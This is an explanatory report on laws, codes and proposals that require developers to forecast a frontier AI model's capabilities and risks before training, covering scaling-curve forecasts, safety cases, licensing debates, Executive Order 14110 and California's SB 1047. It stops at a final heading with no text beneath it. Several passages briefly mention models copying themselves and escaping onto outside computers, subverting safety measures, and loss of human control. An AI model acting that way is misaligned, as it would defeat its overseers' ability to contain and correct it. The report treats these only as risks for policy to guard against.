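# Requirements to forecast capabilities and risks before training frontier AI models

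## What it means to forecast a model's capabilities and risks before training

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its day. Developers usually find out what such a model can do by testing it after building it. Some laws, codes of practice and company policies also require the harder task of estimating, before training starts, what the planned model will be able to do and what harm it could cause.

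Forecasting before training matters because a trained model can cause harm before it is released. Thieves can copy it, staff can leak it, and the company can use it internally. A forecast made before training leaves time to strengthen security, change the plan or drop it. But nobody can test the model yet, so the forecast has to rely on smaller models, older models and judgement.

### The life of a model

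A frontier model is a neural network. It uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review by more than 100 experts, divides the development of a model into stages, from collecting data to monitoring the released product.

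Before those stages, the developer plans how much computing power to use, which data to train on and which architecture (the design of the network) to adopt, and trains small trial models to check those choices. The first and usually the largest phase of training is pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Engineers measure the scale of training by "training compute", the number of arithmetic operations it took, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

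Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on narrower datasets and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then connect it to a chat window, filters that block harmful content, and "scaffolding", which is code that lets a model plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The developer may next use the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, and then release it to customers or the public. Developers continue to fine-tune the model after release to avoid the cost of repeating pre-training.

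In practice the stages overlap. Bengio and colleagues also report that earlier improvements came largely from using bigger models, more data and more computing power in pre-training, while since early 2025 more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A plan for pre-training therefore determines less of the final result than it once did. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is an extreme case. The company DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $10,000 on fine-tuning to give its V3 model much of its R1 model's skill in mathematics and coding. AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, blur the stages further. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the standard stages suit an older kind of system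 with fairly clear breaks between development, validation and deployment, and tests before deployment are a weak guide to how an agent will behave in use.

"Pre-training" is also easy to confuse with "before training". Pre-training is a phase that can last months, while "before training" means the time up to the start of the run. Official documents use "pre-training" for both. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) does so in a single sentence, advising developers to evaluate a model during "pre-training" and to look for errors in their "pretraining predictions", a phrase most naturally read as forecasts made before the phase began. A law that required a "pre-training risk assessment" could be read as requiring either a document that the developer finishes before the run starts or tests on a half-trained model weeks later.

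### Tests, thresholds and frameworks

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities. Researchers first work out how someone could cause severe harm with a model's help. They write tasks that stand in for the abilities this person would need from the model, then try to get the model to score highly. They also decide what level of ability would make misuse possible and translate that level into a score. If the model falls short of that score, the developer can argue that misuse is implausible and that the model needs no special safeguards.

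A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models that year because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help create such weapons. The safeguards included tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

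A company sets out its tests and planned safeguards in a safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's criteria for choosing which abilities its framework covers. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible causal path to severe harm. The harm must be something people could not already cause with the tools of, say, 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to prevent once the process has begun. These criteria give forecasters a fairly clear list to work from, but they don't help with dangers that nobody has thought of. The same assessment gave the framework zero for its procedures to look for unfamiliar risks before deployment.

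A capability threshold marks what a model could do for somebody. It leaves out how likely harm is, including how many people would try to cause it and how well anyone would defend against them, so strictly speaking it does not measure risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with older industries, where safety engineers express risk as severity times likelihood and set limits on the result. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI developers rely on capability thresholds anyway, presumably because they can test a model's ability and have no comparable test for the chance of an attack.

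### What the developer knows and what it has to infer

On the eve of a training run the developer knows a good deal, and the UK paper contains an early official inventory. The government published it on 27 October 2023, days before the first AI Safety Summit, and described it as a "potential menu" for a handful of companies. It bound nobody, and its interest now is mainly historical. Before training, a developer following the menu would tell the government:

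- what the model was for, its architecture and the data it would learn from
- the most compute the developer planned to use, where the chips were and who supplied them
- evidence from smaller models that the full run did not pose unacceptably high risks
- its plans for evaluations, and the dangerous capabilities it predicted
- an overall argument that the run was low-risk enough to go ahead

The developer already has most of this information, but it has to predict the capabilities by looking for a trend. The UK government suggested testing predecessor models, or similar ones, to see how dangerous abilities grow with a model's size. This is easier with a family of models that differ in only one or two respects, such as the amount of data or training compute.

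METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, included a version of the method in a template framework for developers. The developer trains several models with increasing amounts of compute and gives each the same evaluation. It then fits a curve, S(C), for the expected score at training compute C. To find the compute at which its models should reach the capability threshold, the developer solves S(C) = T, where T is the score that corresponds to the threshold. If the planned run will use more compute than that, the developer forecasts that the new model will exceed the threshold. Some developers use effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms that can reach the same score with fewer operations.

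If the curve is slightly wrong, the developer could train past a threshold before its safeguards are ready. METR's template sets conservative threshold scores, partly because simple benchmarks only approximate the abilities that matter. The UK government similarly suggested that developers set lower "buffer" thresholds and act when a model reaches them. It also wanted developers to report, during training, any dangerous capabilities that had appeared and whether they had expected them, which would have given officials a way to check the forecasts.

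Some errors are harder to cover with a margin. Extending the curve means assuming that the trend will continue, yet new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, as Bengio and colleagues note. The curve also describes models with a particular kind of post-training and set of tools. The finished model may get better post-training and tools, including some that nobody had thought of when the run was being planned. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before deployment do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in practice, even when the system itself is available to test. A forecast before training adds another inference, because the developer has to predict the large model's score from small models, and then predict from that score what people will manage to do with the large model.

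### Forecast, assessment and decision

A rule about the period before training can require a capability forecast, a risk assessment or a decision, and these are different things.

A capability forecast is a prediction of whether a planned model will pass a given threshold. For the biological threshold, the forecast might be a 70% chance that the model will be able to give a novice meaningful help.

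A risk assessment estimates what harm would follow, given the company's safeguards. It combines the forecast with facts about the company's security, who will have access to the model and who might want to misuse it. The same 70% forecast implies a very different risk for a model kept behind a guarded interface than for one whose weights anyone can download.

A decision rule determines whether a training run may start. It requires someone to decide how much risk is too much, and someone with the power to stop the run. No forecast or assessment, however good, can supply either.

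Ordinary risk management already separates analysis from decision. In Ziosi and colleagues' scheme, risk analysis determines the consequences and their likelihood, and risk evaluation compares the result with criteria from the planning stage to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The EU makes the same division in its Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online guide from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists risk analysis as Commitment 3. Commitment 4 covers deciding whether the risk is acceptable and whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model.

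Governments can also move from one kind of requirement to another over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with prenotification, under which a company tells the government about a planned run without needing its permission. Regulators could later require a risk assessment before the run, for instance as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, individual runs might need government approval, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. According to the paper, sharing an assessment would add little work because companies assess risk anyway when they plan a run. This is plausible, but it is less obvious that requiring approval would add little burden, since much of that burden comes from waiting for a decision and risking refusal.

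### One planned run or any future model

A forecast can be about a specific training run ("The model we start training on Monday will probably pass the biological threshold") or about any model a developer might build within some period ("Some model of ours will pass it within 18 months"). The developer can base the first forecast on a known budget, dataset and architecture. For the second, it has to guess at future budgets, research progress and models that nobody has designed.

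Either forecast can be right when the other is wrong, and they serve different purposes. A general forecast helps a company prepare, for example by starting security improvements that will take a year, but it is not enough to decide whether next week's training run should go ahead.

The EU Code calls for the general kind of forecast. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, uses the term "systemic risk tier" for a measurable level of risk, which developers define mainly by what a model can do. Companies that sign the Code must estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. CADE's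 *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which signatories discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide view.

A company could meet this duty without making a forecast for any specific training run. The Code does require lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the company sets in advance, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. The full risk assessment is due before the company places the model on the market.

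### Four positions

People disagree about who should act on these forecasts, and when. Supporters of licensing want a public authority to approve a frontier training run before it can start. Supporters of a reporting duty want developers to forecast and assess a model's capabilities and risks and inform the government before training, but without needing permission to proceed. Others would have developers set their own checkpoints, test their models at those points and decide for themselves whether to continue. Still others would regulate release and use rather than training, because they think most of the harm arises there.

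## The case for government approval before a training run

Supporters of licensing think a government should act before a dangerous model exists, because it may be unable to contain the model afterwards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gives an early and detailed version of this argument, which starts from three problems.

Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall error rate usually falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have improved abruptly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge. Safeguards on a released model are also unreliable, because users keep finding ways around them. Models also spread, and many more people could misuse one than could build one, because in 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions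 of dollars to train but far less to run.

A rule that applied only at release would not cover a model that was stolen or used internally before then. A company might also never release a model, and instead use it to invent things to sell. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that licences for release might be inadequate on their own and that licences for development could complement them.

The paper's examples support its claim about spread better than its claim about theft. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, using the outputs of another OpenAI model. In both cases the developer had already let outsiders use its model, so a strict enough rule at release could have covered them. The paper argues that harm can occur before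 release but gives no examples of it.

Another argument concerns compensation. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece, argues that nothing comparable could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies themselves describe, which leaves "regulation before the fact". This is a good reason to act before the harm occurs, but it supports acting before training only if the harm could occur before release. The testing that the piece recommends would take place before deployment.

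### What the 2023 proposals would have licensed

A licence can cover a company or an activity, such as training a model or releasing one. People who agreed in 2023 that AI needed "licensing" often meant different kinds of licence.

The release licence that Anderljung and colleagues described would work much like drug approval. A developer would show that a new model met a set of safety standards before releasing it widely. To get a development licence, it might need to have good security against theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess risk before each new training run. A company that kept to these conditions could apparently start a run without asking the government again, although the paper leaves open whether to license the company or the activity. Anderljung and colleagues did not recommend licensing for the models of 2023, and reserved it for cases where evidence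 pointed to large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had called for licensing two months earlier, at a U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. An "effort" could mean a training run, a product or a whole company. He was more precise about testing. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit the results. He wanted licences for future systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and said existing models did not need them.

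An agency could not apply Altman's wording directly before a training run, because nobody yet knows the model's capabilities. It would have to decide which runs needed a licence using a forecast of those capabilities, or a proxy such as training compute.

At the same hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The comparison implies that AI developers would also need a permit before building, and Altman agreed that his company's tools should need a licence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, preferred a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a product reaches 100 million people. IBM's Christina Montgomery saw no need for a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Jason Matheny, the chief executive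 of the research organisation RAND, came closer to proposing regulation of training in a statement that Anderljung and colleagues quote. He wanted "guardrails around the models that are being built" and around the compute used to build them, but the security guarantees he described would come before deployment.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley turned the idea into a legislative framework in September 2023. The framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, companies would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit them. A licensed company would not need approval for each training run.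 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also read the framework as a plan to license firms.

### From notice to permit

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed approval for individual training runs as the last step of a gradual path.

A developer would first notify the government of each frontier run it planned. Belfield does not say what the notice would contain, but it might include details of architecture, compute and chips, like those in the UK government's 2023 menu.

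As models became more capable, regulators would require a risk assessment too. The developer might submit a safety case, with evidence about the capabilities and risks it expected, details of its information security, and its evaluation plans. Independent assessors could give feedback on the safety case, or outside auditors could carry out the assessment themselves.

In the final step, the developer would need approval for the particular run. A reporting rule lets a developer start training once it has submitted its assessment. An approval rule might require almost the same paperwork, but the developer could not start unless regulators were satisfied that the assessment was thorough and the risks were low.

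These steps are one of four parts of Belfield's scheme. The others cover security, reports on the use of data centres, and a second approval stage at release, where regulators could demand more tests or stronger safeguards. A company with a permit to train a model would therefore still need approval to sell it. Governments could enforce the scheme by letting only compliant companies accumulate the huge numbers of advanced chips that a frontier run needs.

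The rules would apply above a compute threshold, which solves the problem in Altman's wording because a developer knows in advance how much compute it plans to use. Belfield cites 10^26 FLOP, five times his figure for GPT-4, and expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few systems. He acknowledges that the scheme would be "much less motivated" if progress stopped depending so heavily on compute, for instance because of large improvements in algorithms. The assumption that progress depends heavily on compute is weaker now than when he wrote in September 2024, since more of the recent improvement has come from post-training and from the compute models use while answering.

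### A safety case for a model that does not exist

Belfield's last two steps depend on a safety case, a document arguing that a model is safe, written before the model is built. He takes the idea from Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the AI Security Institute. Under the definition in Irving's *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), a safety case can cover either training or deployment. A developer could write one for the training run alone, which is a narrower task than showing that the finished model is safe to deploy.

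One standard format consists of a claim the developer wants the regulator to accept, arguments for the claim, and evidence for the arguments. Irving expects the evidence to be a mix of experiments, conceptual and mathematical reasoning, facts about the company and the setting, and the failure of a well-motivated "red team" to break the safeguards.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one. Its main claim might be that this run, on a named cluster and with a given plan for testing and stopping, poses no unacceptable risk. Three arguments could support the claim:

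| Argument | Evidence that can exist before the run | What has to wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model will stay below the dangerous threshold | Scores of the last model and of small trial models, with a curve fitted to them | Tests of the model itself |
| If it crosses the threshold, the developer will notice and stop | A schedule of tests, scores that trigger a pause, a rehearsal of the pause | Whether the tests bring out everything the model can do |
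| If the developer fails to notice, nobody will be able to steal or misuse the model | Attempted break-ins by a hired team, limits on staff access | Whether the controls hold when the model is more capable |

A dangerous model gets loose during the run only if all three arguments fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 70% chance of crossing the threshold, the tests then have a 20% chance of missing it, and security then has a 5% chance of failing. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.007, or 0.7%. This calculation is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier failures have happened, because a model capable enough to be dangerous may also be harder to test and contain. According to Irving, researchers disagree widely about whether such models would try to subvert safety measures.

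The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous is the most developed of the three. In November 2024 AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments, which shows how a developer could argue that a system lacks offensive cyber skills. AISI called the template a proof of concept, and it covers existing systems that people can test. A developer that has not started training has to rely on a forecast instead.

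It has also become harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. Irving wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the abilities needed for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. But the argument was already failing for biological weapons by 2025, when three leading developers could not rule out that their new models would help people make them. A company in that position can hardly argue that a larger successor will be harmless, so it has to rely on detection and security instead.

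A regulator would also want the developer to state how confident it is in its safety claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that the main claim in a safety case is often a yes or no, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk", which developers often cannot support in practice. Before training, the stated confidence should usually be lower than it would be at release.

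Irving also wrote that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of 2024. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, who favour safety cases, discussed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) what still had to happen before they could substantially inform decisions. Two years later, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) was still rethinking the foundations of the method. An authority that insisted on a full case would have to refuse every ambitious run, so the licence would amount to a moratorium. If it accepted partial cases, approval would depend on how officials judged the gaps.

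### What other regulators can calculate in advance

Governments already approve some dangerous projects before they start. Belfield mentions rocket launches, certain high-risk biological experiments and nuclear plants. But regulators in some of these fields know much more than those in others when they give permission.

A launch regulator can compare a rocket's expected number of casualties with a limit. To calculate that number, engineers list the ways the rocket could fail and estimate the probability of each, p. They use the flight path and the population beneath it to estimate the number of people, n, whom the debris would hit, then add up p × n for all the failures. Most of the inputs come from physics and earlier flights. An AI developer has no comparable list of failures. At best, it can estimate the probability that a model will cross a capability threshold, but there is no accepted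 way to convert that into an expected number of casualties.

Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of death from a plant because they have a fixed design and failure records for many of its parts. The British limit on that risk is useful only because they can make such an estimate. They also choose what a reactor will do, whereas an AI developer chooses the architecture, data and compute and finds out afterwards what the model can do. The nuclear comparison supports Belfield better on procedure, because operators need one safety case to build a plant and another to run it, which resembles his separate gates for training and release.

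High-risk biology is a closer match. An experiment that alters a virus might make it more contagious, and nobody can calculate by how much. Reviewers look at the original virus, the planned changes and the laboratory, and rely heavily on containment. Anderljung and colleagues chose two comparisons in which regulators also rely more on precautions than on prediction. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it and must fly it under restrictions.

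A training permit could work in the same way. Officials would ask whether the developer's security and controls would be enough if the model turned out to be as capable as anyone reasonably feared, and would approve the run on condition that those controls were in place. This is the most defensible version of the licensing position because it still works when the forecast is wrong.

A permit requirement could also be very demanding. In 2024, Belfield reported that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A permit that required this level would have blocked every frontier training run at the time.

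### Which proposals of 2026 put a gate before training

Calls to require a permit before training have returned in the United States, mostly from the left. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill promoted by Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits to work on "advanced" AI. Its secretary would define "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changed. Laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their data centres and other infrastructure, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

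According to Wilkins, the permits would go to laboratories, so the bill may license developers more than individual training runs. Either way, a company without a permit could not legally start a training run. In November 2026, after the Democrats had won their majority in Congress, Wilkins reported that moderate Democrats had not yet shown whether they would support the bill.

Other calls for caution would not require companies to get a government's permission before training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted by Common Dreams. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies,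 coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

Anthropic's draft bill would have the government intervene when a model is released or used. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The bill would bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

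That last clause would rule out measures the government has already used. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that US export restrictions halted access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026, and that the company restored access only on 1 July. Officials would also find it very hard to show an imminent risk from a model that does not yet exist, so the draft gives them almost no power to act before training.

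The main bipartisan bill in the House, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, has a similar limit. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, The News International reports. The U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which leaves out training and internal use. A House draft from June relied on private audits after training, and IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that it gave no federal agency a veto even over release.

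*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses requiring laboratories to evaluate an internal model before they use it to develop its successor. This requirement falls between a training permit and a release rule, because it would apply before the successor's training but test a model that already exists. Lorica, who is sceptical of new AI regulation, finds it more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, which would first need an enforceable definition. He still asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough to use in developing its successor.

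A national permit would not bind a developer in another country. Senator Graham raised this problem about China in 2023, and Altman answered that some set of controls would need to have global effect. Belfield proposes two international institutions to achieve this. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor national rules. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would limit training indirectly by barring states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Belfield says such institutions could take years or decades to build. They would also depend on inspectors being able to verify how companies use their chips.

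### Capture and delay

Someone could accept the argument for acting early and still doubt that a government agency could do the job. It might be too slow, or it might come to serve the companies it regulates.

Altman now makes a version of the first complaint. In May 2025, two years after he asked for a licensing agency, he told senators that requiring government approval of models in advance would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). He was answering a question about how such approval would help the United States win a global AI race. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also noted a marked shift in the industry's position. The change is evidence about how reliable companies' support for regulation is, but it does not settle whether approval would be slow.

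In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years AI went from struggling to write a single coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move far more slowly. An agency that took a year over each decision would be judging plans the developer had already abandoned.

The number of decisions need not be large, though. Belfield expects regulation to focus on five to ten companies, each capable of a frontier run only once or twice a year, which would mean five to 20 applications a year. Companies plan these runs well in advance, so officials could review a plan while the developer was still preparing it, and a statute could set a deadline for their answer. This estimate counts only the largest pre-training runs. If every substantial round of post-training also needed approval, the agency could have far more applications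 and much less time for each.

A slow agency holds up developers if it has to approve training runs, but it leaves dangerous models in use for longer if it can only intervene after release. Which is worse depends on how likely the danger is, and that is much of what supporters and opponents of licensing disagree about.

Regulatory capture is a harder objection to answer. At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. The exchange shows how few people outside the companies had the relevant expertise.

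Anderljung and colleagues warned that an agency without enough experts would depend on the industry for information and might end up serving it. To reduce this risk, they suggested bringing many interest groups into rulemaking, using independent experts, reassessing the rules regularly, rotating officials between roles and making them wait before they take jobs in the industry. The Office of Senator Blumenthal also proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. To keep the rules from shutting out new competitors, Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for smaller developers, though Belfield's threshold would exempt most of these developers.

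These measures address officials' incentives but only partly address their lack of information, which is worst before training. Officials can test the model themselves at release, but before training they have only the developer's trial models, its forecast and its account of its own security. Outside assessors could check the calculations. The agency could also compare each company's past forecasts with what its models did, but building much of a record would take several years of approvals.

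If a government requires permits before its officials can judge an application, they will tend to approve whatever the largest companies already do, and a dangerous run could go ahead with official approval. Within days of the hearing, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* said Altman's licensing proposal was not "ready for prime time." Anderljung and colleagues, who thought licensing might eventually be necessary, also warned that acting too early could lock in immature standards, and wanted investment in standards and testing to come first.

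## What American bills and statutes have asked of developers before training

American lawmakers have mostly stopped short of licensing and have tried lighter duties instead. A 2023 federal order required developers to tell the government about planned training runs, and a California bill would have required them to judge for themselves whether a run was safe enough to start. The federal requirement ended in January 2025. California's governor vetoed the bill, and the state later passed a law that relies on published safety frameworks and on reports at release.

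### Telling the government about a planned run

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. These are general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report:

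- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what they had done to make it safer

Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters able in theory to perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training would take longer because it is less efficient, but the cluster reports would still have shown officials who could carry out a frontier run.

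Under this simple form of prenotification, developers had to disclose a plan but did not have to predict the model's capabilities, and Commerce could not refuse permission. The order required less than the UK government's list of voluntary practices, published the same week, which included predictions of the model's capabilities and an argument that the training run was safe enough to go ahead.

Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the department about any training run above 10^26 operations it planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer.

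Under the proposed rule, a company could have started training before it had to tell anyone. If it decided on 20 April to begin a run on 1 June, its next notice would not have been due until 15 July. A company that gave notice before training could still have started while Commerce was waiting for answers to its questions. Those questions could cover any "activities or risks" of concern to national security, so Commerce could have asked for a capability forecast, but the rule did not require one.

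The department justified the rule mainly by the needs of the defence industry. It wanted to know which companies could supply advanced models, whether the models were reliable and secure, and whether the government should stimulate their development. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. Notices of planned training would therefore have helped officials promote AI development and prepare for its misuse.

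The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published a year after Executive Order 14110, reported that companies had told Commerce about their safety tests, their large computing clusters and their plans to train powerful models. But the proposed reporting rule was still not final that November, according to the copy collected for AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He could end the reporting duty without Congress because it rested on an executive order rather than a statute.

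### California's attempt to require a safety judgement

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), in the California Senate on 7 February 2024. The original text came much closer to requiring a forecast. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform about as well.

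Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities were those that made it much easier to cause certain disasters, such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for what people might do to the model after training, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools.

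The bill let a developer make this determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a model that already had such a determination or a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. This would have helped a company trying to catch up with its rivals, but it would have been little use to a company at the frontier, which trains a new model because it expects the model to score higher than existing ones.

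A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons to a new state office, under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, before starting the run, it had to:

- secure the model against theft and misuse
- build the capability to shut the model down promptly
- adopt a written safety protocol, with specific tests and the results that would rule out a hazardous capability
- refrain from training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a disaster

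The last of these was a decision rule that applied before the model existed. No official had to approve a training run, but the state could sue a developer that started one unlawfully. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations. Stopping a run in advance would have been harder, because a court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

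The bill also allowed forecasts to be judged partly with hindsight. A determination was unreasonable if it ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk, and a risk counted as foreseeable if another developer or certain expert bodies had identified it by the time of release. Suppose a developer concluded in January that its planned model would be harmless, and a competitor discovered a new kind of danger in September. If the developer released the model in October without taking the discovery into account, it could no longer rely on its January determination. This rule gave developers a reason to update their forecasts, but it also meant that an early determination offered weak legal protection.

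### How the judgement moved to after training

Amendments removed the duty to make this judgement before training. By April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) allowed a developer to decide before training whether its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", so forecasting had become an optional way to avoid other duties. In June, a California Assembly committee analysis described a further change, under which developers would set up governance programmes before training and assess their models' risks afterwards.

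The California Legislature passed the bill at the end of August. The final version still required a developer to put cybersecurity in place, be able to shut the model down, and adopt a safety protocol before it began "to initially train" a covered model. The protocol had to name the developer's testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown. Before training, the developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state's attorney general. The bill now covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model above a lower threshold.

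These duties required developers to prepare for risks more than to predict them. A developer still needed some idea of the likely danger, because its security had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model". But it no longer had to state what it expected the model to be able to do, and it was no longer banned from starting a dangerous training run.

The developer had to do the formal risk assessment later, before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. It could do neither if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a disaster. This rule would have covered internal deployment, so a company that wanted its engineers to write code with a new model would have had to assess the model first, even if it never planned to sell it.

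The penalties changed too. The attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For the cheapest covered model, the first penalty could reach about $10 million. A developer that started training without a protocol but harmed nobody would mainly have risked an injunction.

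### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

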